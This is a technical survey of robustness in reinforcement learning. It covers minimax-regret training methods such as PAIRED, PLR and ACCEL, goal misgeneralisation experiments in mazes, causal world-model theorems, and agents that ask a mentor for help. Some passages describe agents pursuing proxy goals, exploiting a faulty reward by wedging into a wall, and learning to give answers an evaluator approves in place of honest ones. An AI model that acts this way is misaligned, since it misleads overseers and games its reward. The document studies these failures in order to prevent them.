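$$G_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_\theta(\pi')-J_\theta(\pi),\qquad \min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;G_\theta(\pi).$$

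A maze with no path to the cheese no longer affects the choice, because every policy has zero regret there.

Decision theorists have long objected to minimising the largest regret because adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others. Suppose the robot could also fit spikes, which return 0 on firm ground and 12 on ice. The best return on ice is now 12, so the largest regret rises to 8 for the detour and 7 for waiting. The rule therefore switches from the detour to waiting, although the robot doesn't use the spikes in either case.

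### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed minimax regret as a way to choose training levels. They trace the three rules to classical decision theory, crediting Laplace with treating all cases as equally likely, Abraham Wald with the worst-case rule, and Leonard Savage with minimax regret, which he published in 1951.

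Their case for regret rests on tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose there are five levels and a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 in every level. Five others each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the levels, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, so maximising the average never selects the policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret does select it, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

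The worst-case rule would also get this example right, but it fails in another. One policy scores 0 in both of two levels, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects the first policy, which never succeeds, because its lowest score is one point higher.

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the variation within either group.

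### Levels that distinguish a goal from its proxy

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal also has high regret in the levels where the mistake matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues build on this observation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their main example, a mouse has to reach cheese that is almost always in the top left corner of a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

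They classify levels by whether an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy could lose any true reward. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than some amount $C$. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. If walls cut off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing because every policy earns the same true return.

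Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can happen if training ends at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of it.

Theorem 1 concerns average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

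$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)\ge\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{train}}(\pi')-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and discounting is negligible, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 out of 1. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same mouse may get nothing.

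The theorem shows that such a policy is available, but not how likely training is to find it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers one reason training might find it: learning can favour a simpler solution over a more complicated one that scores only slightly better.

Theorem 2 concerns regret. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its deployment return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution. The proof takes three steps:

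1. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The smallest achievable largest regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels.
3. Deployment is one such mixture, and the average regret over it is exactly the shortfall from the best average return.

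The mouse that always goes to the corner fails this test, because its regret is close to 1 in some mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

The comparison between the theorems makes regret look somewhat better than it is, because the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem. An agent within 0.01 of the best average can fail completely in 1% of levels, while a largest regret of 0.01 allows almost no failure in any level. Optimising the average more accurately would also reduce failure in rare levels. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the agent gets within 0.001 of the best average, its average shortfall in those levels is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. The practical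 advantage of regret therefore depends on whether training can find the rare levels faster than random sampling does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that maximising worst-case return gives no such protection when even the best possible return is low on some levels. They also trained agents against an adversary that selected levels for low return instead of high regret. In the corner maze, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

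### How an adversary finds high-regret levels

Dennis and colleagues introduced a training method called PAIRED, with three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The adversary builds levels, and a second agent, the antagonist, plays the same levels as the protagonist. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks.
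2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail. If the agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

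After this training, Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists in human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, agents trained against a worst-case adversary in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. In another maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In the firm-or-icy example, an equilibrium exists only if the robot can randomise. The robot then takes the shortcut one time in six and the detour otherwise, which gives an expected regret of about 1.67 on either ground. The adversary makes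 the ground firm two thirds of the time, which gives the shortcut and the detour the same average return. Without randomisation, the robot and the adversary can keep switching forever. The robot takes the shortcut on firm ground, the adversary switches to ice, the robot waits, and the adversary switches back, so the robot never settles on the detour. Neural-network policies can randomise, but they acknowledge that several agents learning at once may still fail to converge.

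The adversary in PAIRED is also hard to train, because it places dozens of objects before it gets any feedback on the maze. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, avoid this with a version of prioritised level replay (PLR), which generates levels at random and stores the useful ones. At each stage, the program either draws a new level or picks a stored one with high estimated regret. The agent plays a new level without learning from it, and the program stores the level if the agent's estimated regret is high. If the program picks a stored level, it trains the agent on that level and updates the estimate.

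Letting the agent learn from the new levels as well would give it more data but pull it back towards maximising the average. Jiang and colleagues bound how much this can weaken the guarantee. With returns between 0 and 1 and a tenth of training on random levels, the largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by at most 0.2. If half the levels are random, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway.

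PLR can only replay levels that have already appeared. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the results that have high estimated regret. This works if similar levels tend to have similar regret, so that changing one difficult maze can produce others. In the paper's tests on mazes designed by people, ACCEL agents solved nearly all the mazes and PLR agents less than 80%, averaged over the middle half of results.

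### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included zero and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training levels | Test levels | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
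|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels, but on the test levels they scored highly on the proxy goal and poorly on the true one, which is goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, by comparison, moving the coin in 2% of training levels had been enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

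PLR and ACCEL need a way to estimate regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two. The practical one subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The other, an "oracle", replaces that highest return with the true optimum, which a separate program calculates from the map. The oracle shows what regret training could achieve with better estimates, though nobody could build one for most real tasks.

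In the corner maze, every combination of method and estimator generalised correctly when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. In every case except keys and chests with the practical estimator, the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original distribution, which explains the robustness.

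In the dish environment, where the standard training length was 200 million steps, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising with further training when 1 level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it as robust as most of the regret methods were after 200 million. The regret methods took about twice as long per run because they need extra episodes to score levels, but that increase is small compared with training for more than seven times as many steps.

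The dish experiment favoured the proxy by design, since the agent's input recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input recorded each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares. Repeating the dish's position made domain randomisation much worse but hardly affected the regret methods, so the size of their advantage depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through every free cell of one maze, they also found blind spots, which are cheese positions where an agent that usually reached the cheese did not.

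### Levels that training cannot reach

Theorem 2 covers only deployment conditions among the levels the adversary can choose. Minimising regret over mazes without slippery floors gives no assurance about mazes with them, just as an uncertainty set gives no protection against environments outside it.

The adversary also has to find a distinguishing level, even if one is possible in principle. In the experiments, both PLR and the main version of ACCEL misgeneralised when no training level was distinguishing. PLR had nothing useful to replay, and that version of ACCEL could move walls or the mouse but not the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random cell, ACCEL generalised correctly even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. They did not tell the adversary what the proxy was, but the editing rules had to make the cheese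 movable. The CoinRun designers would likewise have needed to make the coin movable.

If every available level is non-distinguishing, no choice among them can help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that later pursues the wrong one. The main application is to agents trained to answer honestly. If the person or program evaluating the answers is right throughout training, "be honest" and "give the answer the evaluator would approve" earn the same reward. The agent may learn the second, and the difference appears only when the evaluator is wrong.

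Agents behave systematically in such undetermined cases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. The agents then chose between two objects at a time, including ones they had never seen. Training did not determine these choices, but in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, and a preference from the first stage often persisted through the second even when it no longer earned reward. Designers who can't supply distinguishing levels might therefore still be able to anticipate which proxy an agent will adopt, though evidence from 8-by-8 mazes with a dozen training objects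 is far from a general method.

### Rewards in rare levels

By design, the adversary trains the agent on unusual levels, so the reward function must be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but point out that real reward functions may be wrong in these cases.

An error of this kind could do more damage when training minimises regret than when it maximises average return. Suppose that in 1 level out of 10,000, a simulator fault lets a robot collect a large reward by wedging itself into a wall. With domain randomisation, the robot would rarely encounter the fault and might never learn to exploit it. A regret-based adversary looks for levels where the robot could get a much higher return than it currently does, so once any episode has triggered the fault, the adversary will keep choosing that level until the robot exploits the fault reliably.

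Sometimes no correct reward exists because the designers have not decided what they want, as with the yellow gem and the red line. A regret method could present the agent with that choice thousands of times, but someone would first have to decide which object earns the reward.

### When the agent cannot see which level it is in

The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. The robot does not see whether the ground is firm or icy, so no plan has zero regret on both. The lowest worst-case regret that any plan can achieve is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term "irreducible" for regret that no available policy can remove.

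Their Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to such cases, with a weaker bound. The shortfall in deployment is at most $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve in deployment. If deployment is 95% firm, the shortcut has the lowest average regret, 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so $g$ = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The detour's actual shortfall of 1.7 is just inside this bound, so the guarantee allows nearly the whole loss that a designer who knew the probabilities would want to avoid.

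Irreducible regret can also stop the agent from learning anything else. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a training set with two kinds of level. In the T-mazes, the goal is at the left or right end of a junction and the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing at random averages zero and leaves a regret of 1 that training cannot reduce. In the ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore shows the agent only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

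One remedy is to minimise regret in rounds. After the first round, the agent's behaviour stays fixed in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret levels. Each later round minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels. Later learning therefore cannot raise the agent's regret in the T-mazes, and the agent can now learn the ordinary mazes. Covering every level this way is infeasible in large environments, so the proposed algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds.

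### Estimating the best possible return

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. For most tasks nobody knows it, and designers who could compute the optimal policy for every level would have little need to train an agent.

In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomisation, although it had done well in the other two environments. With the oracle it succeeded, so the poor estimate was the problem. The practical estimator compares the agent with its own best performance in the level. Suppose the best plan opens three chests, for a return of nearly 3, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its estimated regret is then about zero, although its true regret is nearly 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent seldom gets a high return by chance in levels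 with only three chests, so the adversary underrated the levels that would have corrected the agent. They suggest that ACCEL made matters worse because it multiplies the levels it selects, and it had selected the wrong ones.

Other estimators have similar problems. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two most common ones on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. One uses the highest return so far, much like the estimator above, and the other measures how often the agent does better than it predicted. The scores were only weakly related to how much the agent could still learn in a level and tended to rise with its success rate, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well where the researchers could compute it.

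They propose replacing regret with "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is highest when the agent solves the level half the time. This method beat the regret-based methods in their four test domains, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has adopted it. *PACE* (2026) also abandons regret estimates, which it criticises as noisy, computationally demanding or only weakly related to what the agent learns, and instead examines how training changes the agent's parameters.

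Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret but estimate it differently. During an episode, the agent continually predicts its future return. If it expects 0.3 at the start and later reaches a position from which it expects 0.8, then, ignoring discounting and assuming accurate predictions, a return of at least 0.8 was possible from the start and the regret is at least 0.5. The new score therefore rises when an agent reaches a promising position and then does badly from there. Mead and colleagues designed it for mazes in which a few levels are much harder than the rest because the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door. It outperformed the earlier estimates, most clearly when combined with a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it.

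The new score might favour impossible levels because predictions can be too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues set it to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This is sensible for finding difficult mazes, but it could be a serious weakness against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always goes straight to the corner never reaches the cheese in many distinguishing levels, so those levels would score zero, as if they were impossible. Learnability is also zero there, because $p=0$, and so is the estimate based on the agent's best past return. All three measures depend on the agent occasionally reaching the cheese by accident, which happens less often the more reliably it pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate agent, as PAIRED does, but that would help only if the second agent had not learned the same proxy.

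## What every objective leaves for people to decide

Regret training failed in the keys-and-chests mazes because of poor estimates, and in some corner mazes because the editing rules never moved the cheese. Better estimates would have helped with the keys, but no estimate could have moved the cheese. The claim that robustness resists specification covers both kinds of trouble, and sometimes a stronger idea as well. It can mean any of three things:

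- Nobody can write robustness down as a mathematical objective.
- People can write it down, but only relative to a range of environments that somebody chose.
- Once people have written it down, they often cannot compute it or check whether an agent meets it.

Average return, worst-case return and regret each define robustness with an exact formula, which ranks policies once someone fills in its terms. For the robot on firm or icy ground, each formula ranked a different plan highest, so someone still has to choose among them.

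### Trying to include every environment

A designer who distrusts any chosen range might try to include every possible environment. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, once, and each button pays either 1 or 0. That makes four possible environments. If the agent presses button 1 with probability $x$, the three objectives give these results:

| Objective over all four environments | Value | Recommendation |
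|---|---|---|
| Average return, all equally likely | 0.5 for every $x$ | None |
| Worst-case return | 0 for every $x$ | None |
| Largest regret | The larger of $x$ and $1-x$ | Toss a coin |

An agent with many attempts could learn which button gives a reward, but only if the designer excludes environments where the rewards change as soon as the agent has learned them. An objective is useful for choosing actions because it excludes some environments or makes them unlikely. Robustness is therefore relative to a chosen range of environments, no matter how clever the formula is.

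The designer supplies a prior over environments for average return and a list of possible environments for the worst case. For regret, the designer supplies the levels that the adversary can build and decides which plans count towards the best possible return, as the example with the spikes showed. All three objectives need a reward function, and none determines how much performance is enough.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how exact a relative definition can be. It starts from a causal model, which specifies which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities, and it defines each shift as a change to part of that model. An agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred tracks the probability of each state and each shifted version of the environment, and plans accordingly. The paper proves that the value of the best plan keeps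 the mathematical shape that standard planning methods rely on. But someone has to supply the causal model, and the agent cannot plan for a change in a variable that the model omits.

Whether people can compute or check an objective depends on the objective and the range. Finding the best worst-case guarantee can be NP-hard, though not for small problems with rectangular uncertainty sets. Designers usually have to estimate regret because they can't compute it exactly. Average return is the easiest to check, because people can draw levels at random and count failures. If an agent gets through 3,000 levels without failing, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 level in 1,000. To be as confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in a million, they need about 3 million levels without a failure. The result applies only to the distribution they sampled, and they may not have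 drawn a disastrous level that it contains.

So the claim about computing and checking holds for many large problems, but not all. Better algorithms could make computing and checking less of an obstacle, but people would still have to choose a range.

### Uncertainty and incompleteness

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes "uncertainty", meaning unknowns that people can quantify and reason about formally, from "incompleteness", meaning gaps in the formal problem itself. A missile's exact position may be uncertain, but a tracking system can calculate the likely error and allow for it. A medical program that optimises cholesterol levels has an incomplete objective if nobody considered whether patients will stick to the treatment.

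If the robot doesn't know whether the ground is firm or icy, it faces uncertainty. This is true even if nobody knows how likely ice is, because the worst-case and regret objectives don't need probabilities. The problem is incomplete if nobody thought of ice, or if the reward ignores something people care about, such as damage to the floor. All three objectives deal with uncertainty, but none reveals that something is missing, because each can be calculated just as well without it.

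Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which formal problems tend to be incomplete. The closest to robustness is safety. They argue that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Another is a trade-off between well-defined goals, where people may have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other. The choice between the short route past lava and the safer detour was such a trade-off.

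They conclude that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had made a similar argument about supervised learning. The usual way to score a model requires only its predictions and the correct answers, so if people also ask how the model works, they probably want something that the score doesn't measure. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the formal objective and the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but can't easily write ethics as a number to maximise. A mismatch also arises when conditions at deployment differ from those in training.

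Lipton gives an example from Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. The model predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently would treat asthma patients less aggressively and remove the reason for their low death rate. Testing the model on more records from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

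Lipton deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, but the argument does not depend on labelled examples. The CoinRun agents also scored well under their training conditions for a reason that no longer applied when the coin moved.

### Whether incompleteness creates a need for explanations

When a formal problem is incomplete, people can sometimes complete it instead of asking for an explanation, which weakens the argument that incompleteness creates a need for explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves mention that researchers on fairness and privacy wrote formal definitions of what they wanted, and that rigorous research then flourished "without the need for interpretability".

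CoinRun supports this. Researchers could both discover the problem and reduce it by moving the coin, without understanding the network.

However, a formal definition covers only what somebody has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that even after designers build in protection for particular groups, a system may have biases that nobody considered beforehand. Their example is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and turned out to contain unintended gender biases. A test with a moved coin has the same limit, since someone has to think of moving it. An explanation may reveal a dependence that nobody thought to test.

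An explanation will reveal a fault only if the reader can recognise it. The statement "asthma lowers the risk" alarms a doctor, but someone who knows nothing about asthma might accept it. An accurate explanation can also omit the part that matters.

The inference is therefore too strong if it means that every incomplete problem requires an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude more carefully that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. They also exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences and systems that people have studied and validated thoroughly in real use, and they give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Distribution shift weakens the exemption for validated systems, because people validated them under the old conditions.

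### What an agent must learn in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. This might suggest a way to avoid listing shifts, in which designers ask for a causal model and robustness follows. Whether that works depends on what the theorem assumes:

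- **The decision has no side effects that matter.** The agent makes a decision that earns a reward but does not change anything else the reward depends on. Classifying an image fits this description, but walking through a maze does not, so the theorem excludes ordinary Markov decision processes.
- **The environment matters.** No single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables.
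- **The range of shifts is very wide.** The agent has low regret under all "local interventions" and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by setting it to a constant.
- **The agent knows which shift has occurred.** It does not have to work this out from its observations.
- **The variables include all common causes.** The result also has exceptions, but only for environments with very finely tuned probabilities.

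Let $\delta$ be the most expected reward that the agent loses under any of these shifts, compared with the best policy for that shift. Someone who knows the reward function and can see how the agent responds to each shift can then reconstruct the diagram and its probabilities. For each variable $v$ with direct causes $c$, the reconstructed probability $P'$ satisfies

$$|P'(v\mid c)-P(v\mid c)|\le\gamma(\delta).$$

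The error bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An imperfect agent may not reveal the weakest causal links.

A small example shows how the reconstruction works. Its probabilities come from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A robot chooses dry-floor or wet-floor tyres before it enters a room, and earns 1 if they suit the floor and 0 otherwise. The floor is dry with probability 0.7 if no cleaner has come and 0.1 if one has. A researcher who doesn't know these numbers can find them from the robot's choices:

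1. The researcher tells the robot that somebody has kept the cleaner out. It chooses dry-floor tyres.
2. The researcher then describes a mixture. With probability $q$ somebody kept the cleaner out, and otherwise somebody soaked the floor. The floor is now dry with probability $0.7q$.
3. The researcher lowers $q$ until the robot changes to wet-floor tyres. A perfect robot does this when $0.7q=0.5$, so at $q=5/7$, or about 0.714.
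4. Dividing 0.5 by this value gives 0.7, the probability that the floor is dry without a cleaner.
5. The researcher repeats the procedure with a cleaner sent in, and a floor that somebody has otherwise dried. The robot switches at $q=5/9$, so the floor is wet with probability 0.9 and dry with probability 0.1.

Because somebody forced the cleaner to come or stay away, the difference between 0.7 and 0.1 is an effect of the cleaner, not just a correlation. If the robot is allowed to lose up to 0.05 in expected reward, it can switch anywhere between about 0.68 and 0.75 in the third step, and the researcher's estimate will be between 0.67 and 0.74. A robot that only works before the cleaner comes can always use dry-floor tyres, so it needs none of this knowledge.

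The theorem describes a consequence of meeting a specification, but designers still have to choose the variables, range of shifts, reward function and regret limit that make up that specification. It does not cover shifts that introduce new variables or change the reward.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any shift in the range. This is closer to a method for building robust agents, but designers still have to decide which variables belong in the model, and the agent has to learn it. Observations alone often can't show which of two variables causes the other.

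The theorem also doesn't provide an easy way to check an agent, because the reconstruction is reliable only if the agent already has low regret. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, adds that the reconstructed model summarises the agent's behaviour and may not exist as a separate part inside it. The post also objects that real agents have to discover a shift through their senses. Richens and Everitt had already argued that telling an agent about the shift makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told needs the same knowledge. They are right, but an agent that can't find out what has changed usually can't meet the regret limit, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it.

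In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) relax some of the assumptions, extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, including agents that see only part of it. The algorithm in their workshop paper requires a perfect agent, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the range of shifts with a range of goals, in an environment that the agent sees completely. Suppose an agent can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal every transition probability $P$ to within

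$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For 51 subgoals and $\delta=0.1$, a transition that happens 1% of the time has an error bound of about 2.1 percentage points, so the agent could satisfy the condition without having learned that the transition is possible. This matters for rare disasters, whose exact probability can determine whether an agent should act. Richens and colleagues also show that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action don't need a model of these transitions.

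*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret, and allows agents that have stochastic policies or see only part of the environment. What the agent must represent still depends on the test tasks, and no theorem of this kind can show that it makes distinctions those tasks never require.

### Asking for help

Perhaps designers don't need to specify what an agent should do in every unforeseen situation, because it could recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor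 chose its next action.

Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when the agent should ask for help. Five used the agent's action probabilities, for example by asking when no action had a high probability. Two used a program that had learned what training observations look like and flagged unusual ones, with one version examining the game image and the other the agent's internal representation of it. Because more help leads to more coins, they compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

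Every rule for when to ask for help did better than never asking. But asking at random times did significantly better than the rules based on action probabilities, and about as well as those based on unusual observations. With the action-based rules, the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall at the right-hand end, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. We would expect this from an agent that has learned to go right, because a coin in its path gives it no reason to hesitate. Random requests came earlier in the level, when the mentor could still direct the agent to the coin.

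To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels, which is impossible in a real deployment. Both did far better than all the other rules. The one that saw the image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal representation. It asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the program may have failed to use faint information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues also found that seeing the coin had slightly influenced their agents. Either way, an agent's internal state may lack the information that a rule based on it needs.

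Every test level has new terrain, so in one sense they are all unfamiliar. A useful rule has to ignore the new terrain but react to the coin's new position. Which differences should count depends on what the designers want, so they also have to specify those differences or give the agent examples to learn them from.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, followed this up by testing 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but had not interacted with the expert in training. No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In 10 environments, replacing the methods' candidate rules with rules trained under test conditions improved results substantially.

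Danesh and colleagues also had to choose among candidate rules without access to the test levels, so they simulated the test by having a poorly trained agent play the training levels while the fully trained agent acted as the expert. To decide how weak to make the poorly trained agent, they needed to know roughly how the real agent would perform on the test levels. They call this a minimal assumption, because nobody could predict a rule's performance without knowing something about how training and test conditions differ. They left out environments where they could not make the simulation match well enough.

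Recognising a shift is useful only if the agent has a better policy to switch to. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) studied a simulated body with extra policies for a torso three or five times as heavy as usual. When the system did not recognise a shift as one of these weight changes, it could fall back on its ordinary policy. After a change in friction, it did so 98.9% of the time and scored 927, against 935 for the ordinary policy alone. After a change to the gearing, it scored 62.2, against 62.5. The fallback avoided further harm but could not help when the ordinary policy no longer worked.

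A mentor could help, but only if the agent asks before it makes an irreversible mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

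They also give conditions under which an agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk falls towards zero. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and a safe action in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's choice there, this second condition is

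$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant $L$. If $L$ is large, the mentor's advice for one situation can be dangerous in another that looks almost the same. In CoinRun the coin takes up only a few pixels, so the agent may need to move in opposite directions in two nearly identical images.

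## Predicting failure by watching the agent

An agent that doesn't recognise a shift may not ask for help, but people can watch it before deployment and try to predict what it would do elsewhere. They can't always tell. In lava world, an agent that follows a fixed row and one that avoids lava can make the same crossings, so watching more of these crossings doesn't help distinguish the two agents.

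### Two world models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer in such cases. They assume that a causal model, which they call the world model, describes how an AI system makes decisions, and that the system always takes the decision with the best expected outcome according to this model. The world model need not exist as a separate part of the system. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the world model.

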